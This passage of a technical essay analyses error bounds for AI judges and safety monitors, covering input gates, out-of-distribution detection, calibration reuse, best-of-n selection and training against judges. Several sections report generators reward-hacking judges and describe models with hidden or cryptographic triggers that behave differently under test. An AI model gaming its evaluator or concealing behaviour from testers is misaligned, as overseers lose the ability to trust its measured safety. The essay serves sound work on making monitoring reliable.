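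*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* applies the approach to models whose inner workings are unknown. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) adds conformal guarantees to predictions of future violations and rejects the predictions most likely to be wrong. These guarantees assume that the calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable, which is a strong assumption if the calibration runs come from a simulator and the later ones from a real runway.

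A developer could build a similar monitor for a judge by generating test questions with varying amounts of slang, code and mixed language, and recording where the judge makes mistakes. Such a monitor would reject some valid inputs and accept some invalid ones, and both kinds of error affect the bound.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect gate

Take a gate that never leaks but accepts only a share $a$ of the inputs inside the envelope. The evaluator's average error over all inputs in the envelope is at most $\alpha$. In the worst case the gate rejects only inputs that the evaluator would have judged correctly, so every error remains:

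$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) \;=\; \frac{\Pr(\text{error and accepted})}{\Pr(\text{accepted})} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{a}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.1\%$, 10,000 valid inputs produce at most 10 errors on average. A gate that rejects 500 easy inputs could leave 10 errors in 9,500, or 0.105%. One that rejects half the valid inputs could double the error rate to 0.2%. A strict region bound avoids this problem because every verdict in the region is correct, whichever inputs the gate accepts.

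Leaks do more damage. Let $q$ be the share of traffic outside the envelope and $m$ the share of that traffic which the gate misses. Nothing limits the error on leaked inputs, so the bound has to count all of them as errors:

$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) \;\le\; \frac{(1-q)\,\alpha + q\,m}{(1-q)\,a + q\,m}.$$

Suppose the advertised error limit $\alpha$ is 0.1%, 2% of traffic is outside the envelope, and the gate accepts 10% of those invalid inputs and rejects 5% of valid ones. Of 100,000 inputs, 98,000 are valid, with at most 98 errors among them, and the gate accepts 93,100. It also accepts 200 of the 2,000 invalid inputs, and the evaluator could be wrong on all of them. There could therefore be as many as 298 errors among the 93,300 accepted inputs, or 0.32%, about three times the advertised limit.

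| Change to the example | Bound on accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32% |
| No gate at all | 2.10% |
| The gate rejects no valid inputs | 0.30% |
| The evaluator's limit is ten times tighter | 0.22% |
| The gate misses half as many invalid inputs | 0.21% |
| 10% of traffic is outside the envelope | 1.26% |

The gate is worth having, but leaks account for two-thirds of the remaining limit. Halving them would lower that limit slightly more than a tenfold improvement in the evaluator would. The figures are for ordinary traffic, and an attacker who keeps resending one leaked message would raise both $q$ and $m$.

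The 0.32% limit is pessimistic because it combines two worst cases. It also depends on estimates of $a$, $q$ and $m$, each with its own uncertainty. A developer can avoid both problems by calibrating the gate and the evaluator together. To do this, the developer runs the gate on a sample of ordinary traffic, valid and invalid, labels the inputs the gate accepts, and counts the evaluator's errors among them. If there are no errors, 935 accepted inputs are enough to establish a limit of 0.32% with 95% confidence. The developer has to set the gate's threshold beforehand, or correct for testing several thresholds.

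*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) also treats the model and its input monitor as one system, and argues that a learned model can't provide the guarantee alone. The proposed monitor divides the inputs into boxes, and the known examples in each box give an error bound for that box, for example through Hoeffding's inequality. A second figure gives the probability that the monitor can confidently classify a future input. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but loose. With 1,000 examples and no errors, it bounds the error rate at 3.9% with 95% confidence, while the exact binomial bound is 0.3%.

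A joint bound holds only while the mix of valid and invalid inputs in the traffic stays the same. If the invalid share rises, the developer needs separate figures for $a$ and $m$ to calculate a new bound, so it makes sense to record those too.

### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

The hardest condition for a gate to check is whether an input resembles the calibration data. Out-of-distribution detectors try to do this by learning from valid inputs alone and rejecting any input that differs too much from them. One technique in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* records which patterns of neurons become active during training and raises an alarm when a new pattern appears.

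A judge can get an unusual question right and an ordinary one wrong, so flagging unusual inputs is not a reliable way to catch errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found in experiments that very good detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that they don't identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. It recommends assessing monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. Joint calibration does this by counting the errors that remain after the gate.

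Even recognising unusual inputs is impossible in general. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can approach the lowest achievable error for every pair of valid and invalid distributions, even as the number of valid examples grows. One obstacle is overlap. Suppose an envelope covers questions from students, and professionals sometimes send identical ones. The best detector accepts the shared questions if professionals are rare and rejects them if professionals are common. The training data contain only students' questions, so they are the same in both cases and can't show which detector is better.

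Input validation can fail even when valid and invalid inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that any finite set of valid examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between valid and invalid inputs. A detector that allows for all of them has to reject most new valid inputs. If a share $q$ of the traffic is invalid, no method can guarantee an expected error below $q(1-q)$. When $q = 2\%$, this limit is 1.96%, only slightly below the 2% error of a gate that accepts everything.

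Detection becomes learnable under further conditions. In the table, "eventually" means that the error falls as examples accumulate, but the number needed to reach a given error depends on the unknown distribution.

| Condition, in addition to no overlap | How the detector works | Learnable? | Is a number of examples fixed in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Valid and invalid inputs are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Accepts anything within $\tau$ of a valid example | Eventually | Yes, if the valid inputs fit in a region of known size |
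| The density of valid or of invalid inputs changes no faster than a known rate | Accepts inputs close to examples, or where valid inputs are dense | Eventually | Yes, if the valid inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Valid inputs form a convex region | – | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Valid inputs form a convex region and have a density | Accepts anything between the valid examples | Eventually | No |

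The distance-based method never accepts an invalid input, because none lies within $\tau$ of a valid example. But it may need a huge number of examples. If valid inputs filled a 20-dimensional cube with sides of $10\tau$, covering the cube would take more than $10^{21}$ examples. Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space. Another problem is that nobody can tell from valid data alone how far away the invalid inputs are.

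A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Garov and Chaudhuri illustrate the difficulty with a disc that has nearly all its probability on the rim. Joining sampled rim points, however many there are, gives a shape that touches the rim only at those points, so it excludes almost every future input. Llama's box of harmful prompts similarly missed most new ones. The convex region spanned by the same examples would fit inside that box, so it would miss at least as many.

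For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection is learnable without overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition in principle, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10{,}000}$ different texts of 2,000 tokens.

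They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different algorithms. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between valid and invalid inputs. Such a gap is plausible between English and French, but much less so between the programming questions in a calibration set and slightly harder ones. A developer who relies on a gap should therefore list it in the contract as an assumption.

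### Estimating the chance that the assumptions hold

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate the probability that a system's assumptions hold at a given moment, whereas a gate gives only a yes or a no. Engineers first verify the system and write down which combination of assumptions is enough for safety, such as "$A_1$ and $A_2$". For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs a probability, and they calibrate it on recorded data. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs. When both assumptions are necessary, the simplest way is to multiply the probabilities, so 95% and 90% become 85.5%.

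The team tested this on a simulated car that has to get up a hill and on an underwater vehicle that has to follow a pipeline. They grouped the outputs into ten confidence bands and compared the confidence in each band with how often the system was actually safe. The table gives the average gap and the largest overestimate, in percentage points.

| Method | Car: average gap | Car: largest overestimate | Vehicle: average gap | Vehicle: largest overestimate |
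|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of $A_1$ alone | 28.5 | 45.6 | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| Monitor of $A_2$ alone | 24.1 | 43.6 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Product | 12.9 | 18.0 | 10.7 | 18.4 |
| Product, squared | 21.3 | 17.5 | 23.9 | −4.4 |
| Logistic regression on both | 12.9 | −1.8 | 7.9 | 14.3 |

Multiplying the two monitors' outputs roughly halved the average gap for the car but hardly changed it for the underwater vehicle, where one monitor was already fairly good. A negative figure means the confidence was below the true rate in every band. Squaring the product achieved this for the underwater vehicle but made the average gap much larger. Logistic regression, which fits a formula to the two outputs, did at least as well as the product on every measure here, but it needs data from both monitors running together.

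Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that both assumptions hold, given the product of the two monitors' confidences. Suppose each monitor's confidence is off by at most $e$. If the product is $x$, each confidence must be at least $x$, so each assumption holds with probability at least $x-e$. If the assumptions are independent given the product, both hold with probability at least $(x-e)^2$. For $x = 90\%$ and $e = 5\%$, the bound is only 72%.

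They describe independence as a conservative assumption unless violations share a cause, but a shared cause is the safer case when confidences are multiplied. The product underestimates how often two assumptions both hold if they tend to fail together, and overestimates it if they tend to fail at different times. For example, two confidences of 60% multiply to 36%, but if the failures never coincide, both assumptions hold only 20% of the time.

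These estimates are precise enough to trigger an alarm, but not to preserve a tight error bound. Suppose an evaluator errs at most 0.1% of the time when its assumptions hold, and they hold with probability 85.5%. If every other case counts as an error, the overall error bound is 14.6%. To keep it below 0.2%, the estimated probability that the assumptions hold would have to exceed 99.9%, and the monitors would have to be calibrated to the same precision. Their calibration also assumes that new conditions resemble old recordings, which is the kind of assumption the monitors are supposed to check.

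### Checking a batch without labels

A developer can learn more from a batch of inputs than from one. In the framework of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, an algorithm receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. It then either rejects the batch or outputs a classifier to use on that traffic. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

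- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most $O(\lambda) + \varepsilon$, where $O(\lambda)$ means a constant times $\lambda$.
- **Completeness:** if deployment inputs have the same distribution as training inputs, the algorithm accepts.

The term $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, on training data plus in deployment, that any single rule in the algorithm's class can have. It is zero if one rule in the class makes no errors in either setting. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\lambda$.

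Soundness holds no matter how the inputs have changed. Completeness is a limited guarantee, because it allows the algorithm to reject a batch whose inputs have changed harmlessly.

One way to test a batch is to measure how much of it falls where plausible rules disagree. In the earlier severity example, labelled data placed the unknown cut-off for harm between 0.3 and 0.6, so a classifier that uses 0.45 can be wrong only about messages in that range. If these make up 0.5% of the new traffic, the classifier's error rate on that traffic is at most 0.5%, whatever else has changed about the traffic. If they make up 20%, the algorithm should reject the batch. The test requires no labels from the new traffic, but it works only if the true rule is still a cut-off and has not moved.

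The algorithm can also compare moments, which are averages of the input's coordinates and of their products. It rejects the batch if these averages differ too much from those in training. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the verdict. This works when one polynomial is never above the true rule, another is never below it, and the average squared gap between them is small on training data. The squared gap is a polynomial, so moments of high enough degree determine its average. If the moments match, the gap must be small in deployment too.

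Showing that two distributions are close can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates $d$. Matching moments takes far less data, but how much depends heavily on the class of rules. A halfspace is a rule that flags an input when a weighted sum of its coordinates passes a threshold.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a threshold of zero | Isotropic log-concave, which includes the standard bell curve | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
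| All halfspaces, if $\lambda = 0$ | Standard bell curve | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| All halfspaces | Standard bell curve, or uniform on ±1 | $d^{\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Regions bounded by $\ell$ halfspaces | Standard bell curve, or uniform on ±1 | $d^{\tilde{O}(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on ±1 | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Convex sets | Standard bell curve | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |
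| Monotone functions | Uniform on ±1 | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |

The second row combines both methods. Disagreement regions alone fail when a halfspace gives nearly every training input the same label, because there is then little information in the data about where its boundary lies. In that case the algorithm uses moments to check that the rare label stays rare in deployment, and gives every input the common label, so a classifier for rare threats would miss all of them.

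Checking for shift is much harder than ordinary learning for convex sets and monotone functions (those that never switch from 1 to 0 when a coordinate increases). Ordinary learning takes about $2^{\sqrt{d}}$ steps. For $d = 100$, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$.

"Efficient" is a theoretical term here. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the exponent $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the third row is already 400. Even degree-four moments are impractical to compute for a large language model's internal representation, since 4,096 coordinates have about 12 trillion of them.

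*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to neural networks that output a number, as a scoring judge does. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. Its root-mean-square error is at most the best achievable training error plus $\lambda$ plus $\varepsilon$. The method assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but it needs a limit on how extreme the correct scores can be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind is necessary, because a rare input with an enormous score could otherwise dominate the error. A judge that marks from 0 to 10 meets this requirement automatically.

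All these algorithms train their own classifier, so they can't certify an existing judge. They come closest to fitting a safety classifier with a small final layer, like the classification heads discussed earlier, because such a layer is a halfspace. The developer would still have to show that the language model's representations of training messages have a suitable distribution. Klivans and colleagues note that a further test could replace this assumption for halfspaces with a threshold of zero.

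### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Two papers from 2026 prove that unlabelled data can't protect a judge from unrestricted conditional shift. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) considers a judge that reports the probability that an answer is correct. Its calibration error is the average gap between the reported probability and the true rate. A developer has labelled data from an old task but only unlabelled inputs and scores from a new one. Without limits on conditional shift, every method of adjusting the probabilities leaves a calibration error of at least 1/4 on some new task.

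The proof uses a new task in which every input is identical. In one possible world 25% of the answers are correct, and in another 75% are. The developer's data are the same in both worlds, so any method reports the same probability $q$ in both. The error is $|q - 1/4|$ in one world and $|q - 3/4|$ in the other. These can't both be below 1/4, and at $q = 1/2$ both equal 1/4. The 1/4 depends on the choice of worlds, and with correct rates of 0% and 100% the same argument gives an error of at least 1/2.

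*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets, which contain every verdict the judge has not ruled out. A set with one verdict is a decision, and a set with both "correct" and "incorrect" is an abstention. Suppose the sets must contain the right verdict with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under any conditional shift. Then the set must include "correct" with at least that probability in a world where every answer is correct, and "incorrect" with at least that probability in a world where every answer is wrong. The judge can't tell these worlds apart, so both requirements apply at once, and the average set has at least $2(1-\alpha)$ verdicts.

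For $\alpha = 10\%$ this is 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the judge can decide at most 20% of cases. It could do equally well without reading the answers, by flipping a coin in 20% of cases and abstaining in the rest, which would make it wrong in 10% of all cases.

These results are consistent with the positive ones, which also use only unlabelled data from deployment, because the positive results give an error bound that depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a batch consists of identical messages that were harmless in training. In one world they are still harmless, and in another, a new policy makes them harmful. The inputs haven't changed, so completeness requires the algorithm to accept the batch in both worlds. In the first world, one rule is right in both training and deployment, so $\lambda = 0$ and the error is at most $\varepsilon$. In the second, every rule is wrong in either training or deployment,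 so $\lambda = 1$ and the bound allows an error of 100%. Soundness holds in both worlds, but the developer can't tell which bound applies.

Shihab and Afrin make the same dependence explicit in their method, which adjusts prediction sets when the proportions of known groups change. The sets contain the right verdict with probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta_w-\tau_A-\kappa$. The developer chooses $\delta_w$, which covers uncertainty about the proportions, while $\tau_A$ measures changes in the inputs within groups and $\kappa$ measures conditional shift. Without further assumptions, unlabelled data give no upper limit on $\tau_A$ or $\kappa$. A labelled audit can show that their sum is at least a certain size, but passing the audit doesn't show that the sum is zero.

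Unlabelled data are much more useful if conditional shift is absent. Afrin and Shihab show that a developer can then calculate the average loss on the new task by giving more weight to old labelled examples whose inputs have become more common. The developer must know the exact weights, and every kind of input in the new task must also occur in the old one.

A contract for a batch check therefore needs a declared limit on $\lambda$, which validation can't enforce. Suppose a rule classifies every training message correctly, and then a policy change reverses the correct label for 3% of messages. Any rule is wrong about those messages either before or after the change, so $\lambda = 3\%$. An older type of guarantee, which Klivans and colleagues describe as slow to compute, has an error limit of $2\lambda + \varepsilon$, or just over 6% here.

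## Which uses break the bound even when every input passes validation?

A gate checks one input at a time, so it can't enforce fair-use assumptions, which concern how the evaluator is being used and has been used before. Signs of a breach appear in the logs, the settings and the order of the developer's steps.

### Repeated checks

A bound usually applies to one verdict, while users notice errors over a whole task, where a false-alarm rate of 5% per check can grow to 40% over ten independent checks. In general, if $p$ is the rate per check and $n$ the number of checks in a safe task, the rate per task is $1-(1-p)^n$ when the checks are independent. Without independence, Gao gives only the limits

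$$p \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one false alarm}) \;\le\; \min(1,\,np).$$

The lower limit applies if the same tasks cause a false alarm at every step, and the upper limit applies if no task causes more than one false alarm. Missed detections add up in the same way when an agent takes several separate harmful actions and the monitor has to catch all of them.

To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% per task over ten steps, a developer could certify a rate of 0.5% per step, which takes 598 clean and independent steps. Gao instead records the highest score in each safe task and sets the threshold on those maxima. This takes 59 independent tasks, or 590 steps, but the steps within a task no longer have to be independent.

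The resulting threshold is valid only for tasks like those in the calibration set. Longer tasks give the score more chances to cross the threshold, so the contract should cap the number of checks per task. A count of checks in the log will reveal a breach. Gao also warns that a system that stops at its first alarm needs its own calibration, because stopping prevents later attempts.

### Retrying until the judge accepts

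Suppose a chatbot can't solve a problem, and a judge wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. If software requests a new answer after every rejection, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer within 50 independent tries is $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. The judge still errs on only 1% of the answers it marks, but the user receives only the accepted answer, which is wrong.

The risk is smaller when the chatbot can solve the problem. Let $c$ be the chance that an answer is correct, and suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

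$$\frac{(1-c)f}{c+(1-c)f}.$$

With $f=1\%$, this share is about 1% if the chatbot is right half the time, and about 50% if it is right once in a hundred tries. More tries don't change it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect checker therefore limits accuracy however much computing power is available. In their programming tests, the best number of tries was often below 10 once they counted the harm from wrong answers.

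On some problems, only wrong answers pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined models that learn to write code by trying to pass incomplete test suites. In 12% to 14% of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed, every program that passed was wrong.

Another common method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its ability to find a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces the exploit and how many answers it generates. The selected answer can be wrong but accepted only if at least one of the $n$ candidates is, so the chance of this is at most $n$ times the chance for a single answer. If 1% of all answers are wrong but accepted, a declared cap of 16 candidates still limits this chance to 16%.

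Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of picking the best of 16 programs on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, both wrote and judged the programs. The judge's pass rate exceeded the share of programs that passed hidden tests by 20 percentage points with one candidate and by 58.8 points with the best of 16. The share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family still had a gap of 37.8 points.

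Less aggressive selection helps a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, selected candidates at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Moderate settings improved outcomes, but none was best on both of the study's measures under every type of error.

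A developer who needs best-of-16 can calibrate the whole procedure by running it on fresh questions, labelling the winning answers and applying the binomial bound to them. If 59 winners are all correct, the error rate of winning answers is at most 5% with 95% confidence, for the same generator, judge and number of candidates. A log of every candidate, including rejected ones, would reveal undeclared selection. Someone who deliberately evades an evaluator is also selecting inputs by its verdicts, so a statistical bound does not protect against evasion.

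### Training and prompt search against a judge

Training against a judge makes the effect of selection permanent, because the generator learns to produce what the judge accepts. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, using its own verdicts as the reward. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Among wrong answers, the share accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

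The reward was the cause, because when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between it and the judge's pass rate did not widen. Using more judges gave only partial protection. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if every model did, still accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, up from 44%. Training doesn't always have this effect, which appeared in only three of five runs with another model, Gemma.

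This judge accepted most wrong answers from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a judge with a certified 1% limit would deteriorate. Better judges seem to deteriorate less. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time gave sharply rising scores while the panel's scores levelled off. With a judge that agreed 92% of the time, the judge's and panel's scores rose together.

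The outcome also depends on how often the generator exploits the checker's errors at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the initial share of responses that did this. At 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout. At 30%, both rose at first and then correctness fell, so an early test would have shown nothing wrong. At 50%, correctness fell from the start.

Zhou's design resists this pressure by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer. If its own answer is independent, such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The method backfires when the judge can't solve the problems. For the 1.7-billion-parameter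 judge in the programming test, it widened the gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

Searching for a better prompt can exploit a judge even when no model is trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions of an agent reviewing documents. The pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects. The optimiser had added standard phrases full of vocabulary the judge rewarded.

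Wahi's safeguards include test cases withheld from the optimiser. In the largest suite, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 on the 19 withheld, so the gain did not come only from fitting the prompt to those 81 cases. But if the same judge marks both sets, vocabulary that it scores highly raises scores on both. Detecting this requires labels that don't come from the judge, such as Zhou's hidden answer key.

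Other judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers that Zhou's training judge had accepted, so keeping the certified judge out of training isn't enough. The developer has to recalibrate on the new generator's answers, and the training log should list every judge whose verdicts were used to train the generator.

### Changed settings and empty replies

The judge's contract fixes a token budget, and a budget that is too small can leave a monitor with no verdict. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini scored all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99. With a limit of 16, none returned a valid score. Hidden reasoning counted towards the limit and used up all 16 tokens, so the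 visible reply was empty.

The surrounding software determines how an empty reply is scored. In Leong's initial screening, it recorded empty replies as 1.0, the highest risk. Twelve of 31 models therefore appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong at first suspected their training. Software that recorded empty replies as the lowest risk would have passed every harmful prompt.

A token limit that works for ordinary messages can also fail for harmful ones. Half of o3's replies to simple harmless queries were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but the harmful prompts needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve gives over 99% valid replies for the harmless queries, while only 13% of replies to the harmful prompts were valid. The two sets differed in length and other features, so harmfulness may not be the cause. The models are now old, but the same failure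 can occur with any model whose hidden reasoning counts towards its token limit.

Even a few empty replies can add more error than a tight bound allows. If 1% of replies to harmful messages are empty and the software reads them as "safe", the limit on missed detections rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Leong's rule is to treat an empty reply as a failure, which in the judge's contract means sending the case to the fallback.

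Default scores can also mislead a developer who is choosing between configurations. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software gave each one the middle score of 3. Measured against the reference scores, these default scores had an average error of 0.92 points, slightly lower than the original judge's 0.96, so the system kept the broken prompt until a person noticed.

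A threshold doesn't carry over from one judge to another. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each judge in each environment, because judges use different parts of a 0–10 scale. An updated judge must therefore be recalibrated even if it is more accurate. Each verdict's log entry should include the model version, prompt, token budget and software version, and whether the reply was valid. If a provider might update a model without changing its name, the developer can regularly rerun a fixed set of inputs and check whether the scores change.

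### Reused calibration data

A bound's stated confidence applies to the procedure for setting the threshold, so the developer has to choose that procedure before looking at the results. A developer can decide in advance to set the threshold at the lowest score among 59 harmful messages, and the bound is valid even though the threshold's value comes from the data. Picking a threshold because its observed error looks low enough invalidates the bound. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, thresholds picked that way met their target in only about half of the data splits.

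Collecting more data after a failed test causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier misses slightly more than 5% of harmful messages. Its developer tests it on 59 harmful messages and requires no misses. If it fails, the developer extends the set to 93 messages and allows one miss. If it fails again, the developer extends the set to 124 and allows two. The classifier has at most a 5% chance of passing each test alone, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one.

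Small tuning sets are especially misleading. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 software directories until it matched the reference scores on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 not used for tuning. Some of the drop may be due to a difference in the reference scores, because engineers scored the 15 directories and a model scored the other 39.

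The simplest protection is to split the data, using one part to try out ideas and another, the calibration data, to certify the result. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that this restores the guarantee but leaves fewer examples for each task. No choice can depend on the calibration data. According to *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025), a method that picks the smallest prediction set has to estimate the sizes from a separate sample.

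The alternative is to list the candidate thresholds in advance and correct for testing all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds simultaneously for every threshold that passes. The developer may choose any of these, such as the one with the fewest false alarms, even if the false alarms are counted on the same data. A developer who can't guess where the good thresholds lie can also start fixed-sequence tests at several points. With four starting points, each test uses a quarter of $\delta$.

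The damage from reusing calibration data varies widely. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reused calibration images when adjusting an image classifier. The resulting prediction sets contained the right label 89.94% of the time, compared with 90.12% for the standard method, and splitting the data removed the difference.

Reuse can do more harm when a system has several stages, like a chain of judges. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, study cases that pass one threshold and then help set the next. If the developer also refits the scoring function on those cases, it may give them unusually low scores that a new case would not get. With $u$ reused cases, $f$ fresh ones and a threshold at the $r$-th lowest score, the guaranteed success rate falls to

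$$\frac{\max(r-u,\,0)}{f+1}.$$

For a 90% target and 99 fresh cases, the usual choice is the 90th score. If 50 of the 99 cases are reused, that choice guarantees only $(90-50)/50$, or 80%. Choosing the 95th score restores the 90% guarantee, and using fresh data at every stage avoids the problem.

A dated record of the candidates, the data split and every look at the labels would show whether a developer kept to the plan. Gao went further and stored a digital fingerprint of the thresholds, then used the test data once. Any later change to the thresholds would produce a different fingerprint.

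### Behaviour that differs under test

A developer might calibrate a monitor on an AI agent's test runs and then use it on the agent's real work. If the agent behaves differently in real work, the test runs are weak evidence about the monitor's errors there, even if every real transcript passes validation. If the monitor is a language model, it may also behave differently.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives lower bounds on how wrong a tester can be in such cases. The tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The unsafe model acts on a hidden condition that holds for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of deployment inputs. Whenever the condition is false, its outputs are identical to a safe model's. Let $L$ be the difference in average loss between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't.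 After $m$ random test inputs, any estimate of the deployment loss has, for at least one of the two models, an expected error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test input meets the condition, so the tester observes the same results from both models. Their deployment losses differ by at least $\delta L$, so any single estimate is off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them. The published bound uses $\delta L/4$ instead, so it is slightly weaker than it could be.

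Suppose the model fails exactly when the condition holds, which is for 0.1% of test inputs and half of deployment inputs. The bound on the expected error is 11.3 percentage points after 100 tests and 4.6 after 1,000. It takes 2,995 tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once, the same number needed to certify a 0.1% error rate.

The model needn't detect that it is being tested. In one of Srivastava's examples, testers rarely drive a self-driving car in snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region. The bound depends on the difference between test and deployment inputs. If testers drew their inputs from deployment traffic, $\varepsilon$ would equal $\delta$, and the bound would nearly vanish after 100 tests.

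A second, much weaker result covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. Its minimum error is $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or about 0.02 percentage points in the example with 100 tests. In the proof, the condition applies to a random set of inputs that contains each input with probability $\varepsilon$, so it is on average as rare in deployment as in testing, a limit Srivastava acknowledges. The result therefore doesn't show that a resourceful tester must overlook a danger that is common in deployment.

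A third result does give a large gap, but only for a model that contains a secret cryptographic check and misbehaves on inputs that pass it. The deployment environment has a key for creating such inputs, so the model misbehaves on every deployment input. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester without the key can distinguish this model from a safe one. This scenario is deliberate sabotage by someone who controls both the model and its deployment environment. It also requires that testers never obtain a deployment input, because replaying one would trigger the misbehaviour.

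All three results concern the worst case, and Srivastava notes they don't imply that ordinary trained models have such hidden conditions. The assumption of identical outputs is also strict, since any other difference in behaviour would give testers something to find. An extension to triggers with less obvious effects is unreliable because it assumes a minimum difference between outputs and then treats that minimum as a maximum.

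Srivastava also calculates how many samples a tester needs when a probe can detect the hidden condition inside the model. For a fairly good probe, whose true positive and true negative rates add up to 1.8, estimating the loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs. If people can label the outcomes of deployment cases, they can measure the average loss directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random cases are then enough for the same precision and confidence.

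Finding out that something is wrong takes far fewer cases. In the example, the model fails on half of its deployment inputs, so five randomly chosen cases have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. The auditors should choose the cases after the model has acted, so that it can't behave differently on the ones they check.

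## What happens to the bound when deployment inputs drift?

Deployment inputs can change even if everyone uses the evaluator as its contract requires. Users pick up new slang, a company starts selling in another country, or attackers find new wording. People may then say the guarantee has failed, which can mean two different things.

The bound is no longer guaranteed once the inputs come from a distribution other than the declared one, however small the difference. The evaluator's error may or may not exceed the bound, because drift can raise the error, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, if customers stop sending the messages that a classifier most often gets wrong, it makes fewer mistakes even though its bound is no longer guaranteed.

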